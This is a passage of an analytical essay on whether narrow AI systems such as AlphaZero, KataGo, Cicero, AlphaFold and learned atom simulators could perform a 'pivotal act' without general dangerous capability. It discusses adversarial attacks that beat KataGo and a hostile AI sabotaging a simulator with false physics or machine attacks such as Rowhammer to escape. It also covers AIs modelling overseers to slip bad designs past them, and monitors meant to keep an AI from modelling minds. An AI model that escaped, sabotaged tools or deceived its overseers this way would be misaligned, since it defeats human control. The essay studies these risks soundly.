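Here p_a is the probability that the network gave to move *a*, and π_a is the share of the search that went to that move. The formula omits a third term, which keeps the network's internal numbers small. Suppose the network estimated a position at 0.2 and the program went on to win. The first term is then 0.64, and training raises the estimate for positions like that one. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent but 60 per cent of the search went to it, the second term pushes the probability towards 60 per cent. The next search starts from better guesses and so produces better results for training the network.

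AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of practice games. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The four-hour figure somewhat understates the training, because 5,000 specialised chips were playing practice games at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the total for chess at about 44 million games.

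This general method produces specialized programs. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. If a laboratory used the method to build a system for some useful task, the system would be specialized in that task and have no other skills to remove.

Chess makes this possible because it is a closed domain. In terms of Yudkowsky's search for a high S(f(*a*)), the rules supply both the world's response f and the score S. They determine exactly which position follows from each move and who has won, and a copy of the program supplies the opponent's replies. AlphaZero therefore never has to find out how its world works. It can also lose millions of games with almost no consequences and without hurting anyone.

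### Planning that stays on the board

People wrote AlphaZero's search procedure, but its neural network might also have learned to plan, rather than only to recognise patterns. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility in Leela Chess Zero, a program with a similar design, with its search switched off. The network processed the board only once before choosing each move, but it still played at a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

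In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The knight move looks terrible to anyone who doesn't see the checkmate coming. If the network looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's arrival on h4 before the knight has moved.

To look for this, they changed a small detail of each puzzle so that a different move became best. They then copied the network's internal activity for a single square from the altered puzzle into its run on the original. If that square held important information, the network should give the right move a lower probability. Copying the square where the third move lands had a large effect, equivalent on average to cutting that probability from 50 per cent to 13. Among most other squares, even the one with the largest effect in each puzzle would have cut it only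 to about 37 per cent.

They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, seriously harmed the network's performance in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple program that read the network's internal activity named the best third move 92 per cent of the time.

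To make look-ahead easy to find, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this behavior varies a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets" how to solve, and concluded that learned preferences can override its look-ahead.

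Training produced planning here, as Yudkowsky would expect, although learning by imitating a search strongly encouraged it. But the network's plans are only about chess. It receives a description of the 64 squares and returns chess moves, and nothing in its training would reward it for understanding the person who can switch it off. A system can therefore plan well without general dangerous capability, as long as its plans can't be about people or the outside world.

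### A superhuman player that loses to a bad one

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, was trained in much the same way as AlphaZero and is far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers could run KataGo's network on any position to see what it would do, but they couldn't see its weights.

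The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo against this trick and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72 per cent of games against the unpatched version when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

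The attackers play Go badly, and most amateurs can beat them. Human experts can also learn the ring trick and use it to beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its practice games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the second, an attacker and KataGo took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. Each defence worked against the old attacks, but new attackers soon got through:

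| Version of KataGo | Positions it examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practised on ring positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Practised on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practised on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

The attacker in the first row used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and the others used variations on the ring. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues rebuilt the program around a different type of neural network, but ring attacks beat that too. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never learn to judge such positions correctly.

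These results count against a simple reading of Yudkowsky's red and blue cars, because they show that a narrow system can fail on cases well within its own domain. KataGo's skill did not carry over to rings of stones, though they obey the same rules as everything it has practised. Even practice on some rings did not prepare it for others that differed in ways people find trivial.

These results also make it harder to treat T and D, a system's ability at the task and its ability to defeat its operators, as single amounts of strength. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and an amateur beats the attacker. An AI that could defeat every rival laboratory might likewise lose to its own operators, who could study a copy of it for weaknesses. But Wang and colleagues could safely lose as many games as they liked while they searched. The operators of a dangerous AI could rehearse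 some attacks safely on a copy, but they couldn't let it actually escape repeatedly to learn how to stop it.

The same weakness would be a problem for a pivotal act. If a specialist AI had to overcome intelligent rivals, they would have every reason to look for its blind spot, and finding it might take only a fraction of the computing power used to build the AI.

### What changes when the game contains people

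Chess and Go programs can ignore human psychology because a good move is good against any opponent. Diplomacy is different because its seven players, who command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, negotiate in private before each turn. Nobody has to keep a promise, but a player needs allies to make progress. Cicero, which Meta entered in an online league in 2022, was the first AI to play the full game at a human level.

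Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* why they couldn't simply use AlphaZero's method. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, enough self-play leads in principle to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Self-play offers no such guarantee when players can cooperate, because copies of a program may develop habits that make sense only to each other. An earlier self-play program was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly with several human players, even when the game had no conversation, because it didn't behave as human allies expected.

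Cicero therefore had to learn from people. Its developers obtained records of 125,261 games from a website. About 40,000 of them included conversations, with nearly 13 million messages in total. The developers took a language model already trained on English text from the internet and trained it further on these records to write messages that matched a given plan. A separate program chose the plan.

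The planner assumes that each player wants to do well but also tends to act as people usually do in that situation, given what the players have said to each other. In the simplest case, it estimates the probability of an action *a* as proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is how often people would choose the action, Q(a) is how much it would benefit the player, and λ sets how strongly habit counts. Suppose that people in some situation keep a promise 80 per cent of the time, and that breaking it would be worth 0.1 points more. With λ at 1, the planner puts the chance of betrayal at about 22 per cent. With λ at 0.1, self-interest counts for more and the chance rises to about 40 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) Cicero used estimates of this kind to choose its own moves and to decide what to propose to the other players. A set of filters then removed messages that were nonsensical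 or would give away too much.

Cicero averaged a score of 25.8 per cent over 40 games, more than twice the 12.4 per cent average of its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. No player gave any sign in their messages during the games that they thought they were playing against a machine.

Cicero had some of the ability to handle people that makes an AI dangerous. To win, it needed a model of what other players believed and intended, which no set of rules could supply. But the model was very limited. Cicero treated conversation only as information about the current turn's moves and didn't account for how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. Its developers also made it largely honest. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) later ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people. They concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*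 that it won through strategy and had difficulty deceiving and persuading people.

Adding people to a game doesn't immediately make a specialist system generally dangerous, but it does change the source of the system's skill. Cicero's developers had to collect examples of human behaviour and start from a language model trained on a wide range of text. Later work relies even more on general models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a test in which any large language model can play the full game without the special architecture and large store of human games that Cicero needed. For tasks that involve negotiating with people, a general system may now be easier to build than a specialist one.

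### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells. Each is a chain of small units called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is easy, but measuring the shape can take months or years of laboratory work. Predicting the shape from the order had been an open problem for more than 50 years when DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest in 2020.

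The laws of physics determine how a protein folds, but calculating the result from them takes too much computing power, so they don't help a protein folder the way the rules of chess help AlphaZero. *Starting at Go*, a history of the problem, says that by around 2010 researchers were turning to statistical shortcuts based on biology. One of these uses evolution. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein have to fit together, so when one differs between related species, the other often does too. Pairs that change together are therefore likely to be neighbours in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

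AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's sequence and searches databases for related sequences from other organisms. It can also use the shapes of similar proteins that laboratories have already measured. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network then builds up two tables, one about the related sequences and one about every pair of amino acids in the protein. The network passes information back and forth between the tables many times, and its design encourages the pairs to fit together in space. For example, if amino acid A is 5 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A can't be 12 units from C.

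A second part of the network turns this information into a shape. It starts with all the amino acids piled up at one point, then moves and rotates each of them into place. It outputs coordinates for the atoms and an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is. The program feeds its answer back through the network several times to improve it.

The contest, called CASP, is a blind test held every two years. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers typically give competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not released, or are still measuring. Competitors have three weeks to submit their predictions. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. *Assessment of prediction methods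 for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives AlphaFold 2's average score over 96 targets as 0.88, on a standard scale where 1 is best.

AlphaFold 2 learned this by imitating known answers, without folding any proteins itself. Biologists had spent decades measuring the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins and depositing them in a public archive. If each had taken six months, the archive would represent 50,000 years of work. The main training took about eleven days. AlphaFold 2 also learned from its own most confident predictions for unmeasured proteins, but it could make these only after training on the measured ones.

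It can go somewhat beyond its examples, often predicting accurate shapes for proteins unlike any in the archive. But its accuracy falls sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it is much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other proteins. It learned to produce the kinds of structure that appear in the archive, which isn't the same as learning physics.

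Yudkowsky uses AlphaFold 2 to argue that critics underestimated what machines could do. In MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, he recalls that some doubted even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers, and he remarks that one hears less of this now. He is right about the critics, but AlphaFold 2 also supports Ngo's point that such challenges have needed less generality than people expected, because it solved most of this one without broader knowledge, such as what a laboratory is.

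### Protein models in 2026

Newer specialists can design proteins and drugs in addition to predicting shapes. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced a drug-design system that it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins. The gain was on the cases least like the system's training data, which would be an encouraging sign that a specialist can handle new problems. But The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, a profile of the company, notes that nobody has independently replicated these results and that no person has yet taken one of the company's drugs.

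Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, trained its ESMC model on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. ESMC works like a language model, but with amino acids in place of words. A related program, ESMFold2, predicts protein structures. In laboratory experiments, proteins designed with these tools bound to their targets. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that a freely available atlas made with ESMFold2 greatly enlarges the known range of proteins. The University of Washington's medical school claims in *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) that its new design model outperforms earlier ones on difficult problems.

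Researchers have used similar methods to train models on DNA that can propose new genetic sequences. Others train networks to predict the results of slow quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces between atoms. Those calculations supply the training examples, so researchers can make more without a laboratory, and the trained network works as a fast but approximate simulator.

General models have now started to do the work of specialised ones. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI claims that its latest general models matched or beat specialised models on most of its computational tests of protein design and related tasks, using only reasoning and ordinary code. It also reports that they were still clearly weak at predicting a complete protein structure, and that specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates in the laboratory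 tests.

If these results hold up, they support Yudkowsky's view that one general method can handle many problems, including some that once needed special programs. They don't support the inference that a system with a special skill will also have general ability. GPT-6 learned about proteins along with nearly everything else, but AlphaFold has not learned to negotiate or hack computers from working on proteins.

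### What point 11 asks for

AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 show that an AI can have superhuman skill without general dangerous capability. Both were far ahead of people at their tasks, and neither could have made a plan to escape from its operators. Anyone who argues that great ability at a hard problem must come with the ability to make such plans has to explain why these programs are exceptions. A person could still misuse a narrow biological or chemical model to cause harm.

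Yudkowsky does not deny that game engines and protein folders are safe, but in point 11 of *AGI Ruin* he writes that he knows of no pivotal act an AI could learn through cheap and harmless practice. A million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, for example, would cost too much. In point 1 he uses AlphaZero as evidence of how easily he expects AGI to pass human ability, because it passed everything people knew about Go after a day or so of self-play.

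These programs relied on large amounts of practice or data, which would be hard to get for a world-changing task. AlphaZero played about 44 million practice games. If each attempt at building a molecular machine took a day in a laboratory, the same number of attempts would take about 120,000 years, or 120 years with a thousand laboratories working in parallel. AlphaFold 2 needed far fewer examples, but they were natural proteins whose structures biologists had already measured. Nobody has an archive of 100,000 molecular machines that melt GPUs. Cicero learned from 125,261 earlier games of Diplomacy, but there is no comparable record of successful efforts to stop a rival laboratory.

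KataGo's failures strengthen the argument because they show that a specialist can have an enormous amount of practice and still mishandle something new, in this case an unfamiliar arrangement of stones. The first real attempt at a pivotal act would involve many things that the AI's developers had never been able to rehearse.

But in point 11, Yudkowsky argues that specialists will be too weak for the task, not that they will be dangerous. That is a reason to expect a narrow system's T to fall below the level needed to stop every rival, but not to expect its D to be high. To reach the inseparability claim, he also needs his argument that an AI able to learn new domains could learn to handle people, and he has to add that nothing else can make up for missing practice. AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 can't show whether he is right, because neither had to make up for missing practice.

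It is also unclear how much of a pivotal act has to be new. In Yudkowsky's own example of how an AI might kill everyone, it designs proteins that a laboratory makes from DNA sequences sent by email, and the proteins assemble into the first tiny factory. Predicting how those proteins fold would once have looked like one of the hardest parts of the plan, but people already had a large store of answers to that problem, and a harmless program learned to solve it. Other parts may also have stores of answers, or may allow easy practice in a simulator. This doesn't settle whether enough of them do for a specialist in physics and chemistry to invent something decisive.

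A learned simulator would be less reliable for training than the rules of chess, however. AlphaZero's search can't exploit a mistake in its network for long, because the rules determine who won. An AI that searches for designs in an approximate simulator has no such check, and a strong search may find the places where the simulator is wrong, much as the attackers found KataGo's blind spots. The best-scoring design might then work only in the simulator. Developers could test the most promising designs in a laboratory and correct the simulator after each failure. How far simulated practice can replace real experiments would then depend on how many experiments they need and how long each takes.

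## Could an AI confined to physics and chemistry invent a transformative technology?

Molecular nanotechnology is the standard example in the debate over whether a narrow AI could perform a pivotal act. Eric Drexler, who later proposed the AI services discussed above, worked out the idea in a 1991 thesis. He imagined molecular-scale factories with gears, belts and arms that would assemble products piece by piece. These nanofactories could also build copies of themselves, so the first one would soon lead to an enormous number. Whoever owned them might be able to melt every GPU or scan a human brain.

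Physics and chemistry are a useful test of the inseparability claim because atoms have no beliefs or plans, so an AI could in principle learn how they behave without learning that people exist. But inventing a technology takes more than knowing how atoms behave.

### An AI that only writes a simulator

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't tell from reading a plan for a pivotal act what it would do. Some readers objected that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with mathematical proofs. Yudkowsky challenged them to name an act that only an AI could work out but that people could safely check, and one reader tried.

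The reader's proposal assumes that human engineers could design very complicated nanomachines if they could see the atoms and watch them move. The AI would therefore produce only the code for a fast and accurate simulation of atoms. Engineers would handle the simulated atoms with virtual-reality headsets and gloves. Each would work on one part of a machine, and standard connections would carry energy or information between the parts. Because atoms jostle unpredictably, the engineers would run a finished design through thousands of simulations to see how rare accidents affected it.

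Manufacturing would probably be harder than design. The first machines would have to be proteins, which biological machinery can make from synthetic DNA, and these would build better machines out of other materials. The reader compared this with writing the first compilers, the programs that translate programming languages, directly in machine code. The work would be miserable, but people would have to do it only once.

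The main product would be a scanner that reads a frozen brain layer by layer. Its owners could then run safety researchers as software, as in Yudkowsky's example, and solve alignment before anyone else built a lethal AI.

A hostile AI might sabotage this plan by writing code that attacks the computers running it, or code that gets the physics slightly wrong, so that the engineers unknowingly build a machine that sets the AI free. To catch false physics, the engineers would compare the new code with slower code they already trusted, on groups of atoms small enough for the slower code to handle, and would search automatically for cases where the two disagreed. Agreement on small groups would not guarantee accuracy for a large machine, because small errors can grow, so the AI would also have to supply limits on the error and proofs that a computer could check.

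The reader even required the code to take the same time to simulate every design, since the AI could otherwise steer engineers away from some designs by making their simulations slow. Extremely thorough security was the only defence against an attack on the computers.

The reader didn't claim that this was a *weak* pivotal act. People might be able to recognise a good simulator and still have no way to make a hostile AI write one. The AI could say that it didn't have enough computing power.

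Yudkowsky replied that he had to think about the idea for more than five seconds, which he called a huge victory. As he summarized it, people would ask the AI for design tools rather than designs, check the tools' predictions piece by piece, and invent the technology themselves before Facebook could catch up. This makes sabotage harder because people choose where the atoms go. He added that the AI would have to be good enough at engineering to build the tool but too poor at strategy to outmaneuver people through the tool's code alone.

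The reader agreed that this was one of the plan's big unproven assumptions, and found it plausible but had no simple argument for it. Another comment said that a narrow AI might be able to write the simulator, though the commenter had no idea how to build one. Having a narrow AI write the simulator would be much safer and need far less checking.

The learned simulators described earlier have since achieved part of this. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) describes one, MatterSim, that learned from more than 17 million calculated arrangements of atoms. It can simulate materials without further training, and its energy errors are below 50 millielectronvolts (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. Its makers used ordinary training and did not need a superhuman programmer who might hide a trap in the code. Nobody has shown that such a simulator can become accurate enough to design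 a nanofactory, but people can build the simulator without starting with a dangerous AI.

Another participant proposed using AI to build "platforms", meaning tools that remove whatever slows people down in some field. People would still do the unfamiliar part of the work, where an AI's training is least reliable. The participant's example was AlphaFold 2, which is harmless and useful, but not useful enough for a pivotal act. Such a platform helps only with problems people could have solved eventually, and rivals might use a similar one to speed up their own AI research.

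### Could it design nanomachines without knowing how to hack?

In a related discussion, somebody suggested keeping a slightly superhuman AI on an isolated computer. A critic answered that an AI able to design working nanotechnology would probably be far better than people at hacking, and would understand attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The critic also expected the AI to model its operators and form deep strategies about them.

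Rowhammer is a good example for the critic because it is a physical effect. An AI that could predict how electric charge leaks between memory cells would understand why the attack works. To carry it out, the AI would also have to know what kind of memory it was running on, which bits to flip, and how to make its own calculations read the right rows. It couldn't learn this from chemistry, though it might learn much of it if its developers also trained it to design computers.

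Someone replied that the critic was assuming an AI would learn all these skills at the same time. Developers might instead build one that was superhuman at nanotechnology but no better than people at hacking or manipulation. The critic agreed, but thought developers would have to watch the AI's internal workings and shape what it learned, and that isolating a system nobody understood would not be nearly safe enough. So even this critic thought that, with effort, skill at nanotechnology could be separated from skill at hacking and manipulation, which is close to Yudkowsky's own "not by default".

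Another objection is that a narrow nanoengineer would leave too much of a pivotal act to its owners. One opponent of pivotal acts argued that nobody has a complete outline of one, and that an AI that knew only engineering couldn't supply the missing details. To melt the GPUs, its owners would have to decide how the nanomachines should spread, what to do about hospitals that depend on computers, and how to deal with governments that considered the release an act of war.

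People can do the strategic thinking themselves, though they may do it badly. A brain scanner would require less of it, because the scanner doesn't have to defeat anyone. Its owners would still have to choose whom to scan, protect the project from thieves and decide what the uploaded researchers should work on. If they can do that, the AI doesn't need strategic ability.

### Keeping people out of the AI's knowledge

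In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant recommended more research on AI that doesn't model people. Many safety proposals instead have an AI learn what people want from their choices or approval. An AI that learns what people approve of may also learn what they fail to notice.

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs a public transport system for a new city. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good to human experts is probably good. If it also has a model of the experts, it may find a bad design that they'll like. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student who studies the subject and scores well probably knows it, but one who studies past papers may only know how to pass.

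Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's designs are faulty, and that experts accept all the good designs and catch 90 per cent of the faulty ones. About 91 per cent of the designs they accept will then be good. Now suppose the AI has learned what experts overlook, so their check is no longer independent of it. If the same experts, as skilled as before, now catch only 30 per cent of the faulty designs, about 59 per cent of the designs they accept will be good.

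Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a system with an accurate model of people would need only a small change to manipulate them. An AI that understood its operators could more easily hide what it was doing or guess which loopholes they had missed. Taking away its knowledge of people therefore lowers D, its ability to defeat its operators, whereas removing its goals would not.

Proponents of confining an AI to physics and chemistry acknowledge several difficulties. A task can contain information about the people who set it, even if it is an abstract puzzle. An AI without a model of people also can't guess what they meant, so they have to specify the task exactly. Even if the AI mastered atomically precise manufacturing, it isn't obvious how its owners would use it to create a better future. Critics add that close human supervision of an AI's reasoning could teach the AI about its supervisors,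 so developers may have to give up some oversight to keep it ignorant of people.

STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, applies the idea to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train an AI only on abstract problems in these fields and use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. According to the proposal, an AI that thought only about science might still build another AI that thought about people. The proposal also says that the best possible problem-solver of this kind would probably tend to seek power, so developers would have to prevent that during training.

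STEM AI might give its owners a decisive advantage, for example through nanotechnology, but it couldn't help them align other AIs, because it would know nothing about what people want. The world might then have better technology for building AI but no better way to control it. To address this, the proposal suggests concentrating on inventions that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a brain as software). The simulator plan has the same aim. Designing a brain scanner would require knowledge of brains, but an AI could know how to image a neuron without knowing how to deceive anyone.

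A similar design appears on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on alignment. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids modelling minds, except in ways its developers have approved. Such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects, so the article presents it as one of the few open candidates for an AI whose limits make it safer to build but still useful for a pivotal act.

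There are two broad ways to build such a genie. One is to give it a monitor that detects when any of its models is becoming a model of a mind. The other is to build it from algorithms that people understand, with no ability to improve itself and little capacity for modelling people. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the genie thought about it, but if it tried to start a new subject every second, they would have 86,400 requests to check each day.

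Developers of this design would still have to solve most of the problem of making an AI accept correction, and Arbital does not claim that the design would be passively safe. A sceptical commenter on the page says it would be shocking if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also thinks that a control method that fails as soon as the AI thinks about people is probably deeply flawed. The second point is a good objection to relying on the restriction to control a hostile AI, but it has less force against a simulator that never had a use for psychology.

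Even if developers can limit an AI's knowledge to physics and chemistry by filtering its training data, the AI still has to be able to invent a transformative technology. This involves simulating matter, searching for a design, running experiments, working out why they failed, and manufacturing the version that works.

### Simulating atoms

Physicists know the equation that governs electrons in ordinary matter, but solving it exactly is infeasible for most materials because every electron affects every other. Researchers use approximations instead. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which works with the overall density of the electrons rather than following each electron.

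Computing time still rises steeply with the number of electrons. In a simple version of DFT, it grows with the cube of that number, so if a calculation with 100 electrons takes one minute, one with 1,000 takes about 17 hours. A more accurate method, whose computing time grows with the fourth power, might take 100 minutes for 100 electrons and almost two years for 1,000.

Learned simulators avoid most of this computation, but even a network that reproduces density functional theory (DFT) perfectly will also reproduce its errors.

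*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, recounts an attempt at Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. In the early 2000s, a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build objects from diamond a few atoms at a time. It designed a microscopic tool to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, a tool can hold its load only by forming a chemical bond with it, and that bond has to break at the right moment.

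In one simulation, a tool that held the carbon with germanium atoms failed to leave it behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal finds this surprising, because the carbon would have to end up in a higher-energy state. Simulation alone did not settle whether the most basic step would work in this case.

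This also exposes a weakness in the simulator plan. Building a machine atom by atom consists of local chemical reactions, and the reader who proposed the plan expected quantum effects to matter mainly in such reactions, since most of a nanomachine would behave almost classically. The head of a molecular nanotechnology company has said that current simulation codes are far less precise than required.

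Critics of titotal's essay replied that a better approximation could still exist despite the limits of today's methods, and pointed to AlphaFold's success with proteins. Their reply is fair, and it supports the case for a narrow AI because finding a better approximation is a problem in mathematics and physics. A general reasoner might find one too, but the task doesn't obviously require knowledge of people.

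### Searching for designs

Narrow tools are already very good at producing candidates. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* reports that GNoME, a DeepMind program, predicted more than 2.2 million new stable crystals. But *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that two materials scientists, Cheetham and Seshadri, found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were at once new, credible and useful.

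In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested how often such predictions are correct. They chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and used X-rays to identify what had formed.

Only six compounds formed a structure that at least one database had predicted to be the stable one, and two of those were already known. Ten formed disordered versions, in which different elements shared positions that were separate in the prediction. Eleven separated into mixtures of other substances. Four of the 34 formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before, though one of these wasn't the structure the databases had predicted. Arc melting is only one way to make a compound, so some of the others might form by another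 route.

Most of the 34 had a predicted stability margin below 50 millielectronvolts per atom, the limit on MatterSim's errors. Errors partly cancel when researchers compare similar structures, but margins this small leave little room for mistakes.

A specialist tool could have prevented some of the failures. A model that uses only a compound's formula estimated a more than 50% chance of disorder for most of the ten disordered cases. Human knowledge of chemistry may also help. Di Gianluca and colleagues contrast their results with those of an earlier team that worked within one well-understood chemical family and succeeded with 15 of 16 compounds. Another team, working with sulfides and selenides, failed with all 15 it tried.

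Designing a nanofactory would require a harder search than any of these. A crystal repeats one small pattern, but a factory needs many different parts that work together, and someone must decide what each part does. Human engineers do this in the simulator plan. Without them, the AI would need to divide a large goal into smaller ones, which is a kind of planning, though that planning might concern only molecules.

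### Running the experiments

The best-known attempt to automate this stage is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mixed and heated powders while software planned the experiments and interpreted the results. In 2023, its developers reported that it had worked independently for 17 days and made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted. According to Chemistry World, it ran 21 experiments a day.

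In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues used the A-Lab's results to illustrate the pitfalls of automated discovery. They re-examined its X-ray data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the compounds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted ones, and that other researchers had already reported most of the rest. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, conceded that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had.

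The developers later corrected their paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. They removed another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The corrected total is 36 compounds out of 57 attempted.

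The A-Lab's total includes partly disordered versions of its targets, which its critics count as different materials, so the two sides were partly counting different things. The robots could clearly mix and heat large numbers of powder samples. The dispute was about whether the software had correctly identified the products, and people had to check this to resolve it.

*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) says that predictions now outnumber syntheses by orders of magnitude, and that automated laboratories have not considerably changed the rate at which people make new materials. One reason is that published recipes often leave out important details, some of which nobody may know. Neither a narrow AI nor a general one can learn those details from records that don't contain them.

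Good advice from a general AI may not make up for inexperience either. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. Of those who could consult language models from mid-2025, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. So few people finished that the difference means little. Newer models might help more, and experts might benefit more than novices. But the trial is evidence that access to a knowledgeable adviser isn't enough to give a person the skills needed to handle materials.

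### Finding out what went wrong

The Nanofactory Collaboration's experiments failed because the researchers could not get a clear image of a diamond surface, a problem its simulations had not included. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only team that tried to put the Collaboration's ideas into practice. After ten months the team had only a few blurred images, and without a good one nobody could tell whether an atom had gone where it should.

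Moriarty explained to titotal that the problem was the microscope's tip, which has to end in the right arrangement of atoms. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. They eventually switched to silicon and had more success, including with a tiny switch that they operated by mechanical force.

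Narrow tools can help when somebody already knows what kind of fault to look for. Moriarty has suggested using machine learning to classify microscope images and prepare microscope tips. An unexpected fault is harder because the tool may not model its cause. titotal gives the example of a colleague who keeps accidentally contaminating the samples. To identify that cause, an AI would need a model of the laboratory that includes people and their mistakes.

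An AI that ran a laboratory by itself would therefore probably need some of the knowledge that STEM AI is supposed to leave out. But human scientists can keep looking for the faults themselves and give the AI only the physical measurements. This keeps the AI narrow but limits the project to the speed of its human staff.

### Manufacture

The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to assemble a simple structure first, then run many tools at once, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. It hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030. Its own simulations showed a problem with running the tools side by side, because two that met would tend to fuse or pull hydrogen atoms off each other, which would make them useless.

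Other kinds of nanotechnology exist. Chemists have built cars the size of a molecule, which reach about 300 nanometres an hour. At that speed, crossing a finger would take roughly eight years. Biologists can fold DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA robot to attack tumours in mice. Since proteins and DNA already assemble themselves, the protein-design programs described earlier might help most with the first, biological stage of a nanofactory. titotal doubts that protein machines would solve the chemical problems of the next stage, such as tools sticking to each other.

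titotal guesses that Drexler's kind of nanofactory is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. Its supporters have been far too optimistic before. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology no later than 2010. He now says that his argument about AI risk doesn't depend on it, which is reasonable, because an AI could be dangerous in many other ways. A weak pivotal act based on nanotechnology does depend on it.

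### How much a faster simulator would help

Suppose simulation takes up a fraction p of a project's time, and an AI makes it s times faster without changing anything else. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If simulation is 40 per cent of the work in a ten-year project, making it 100 times faster still leaves a project of about six years. If simulation is 90 per cent of the work, the same speed-up cuts the project to about 13 months.

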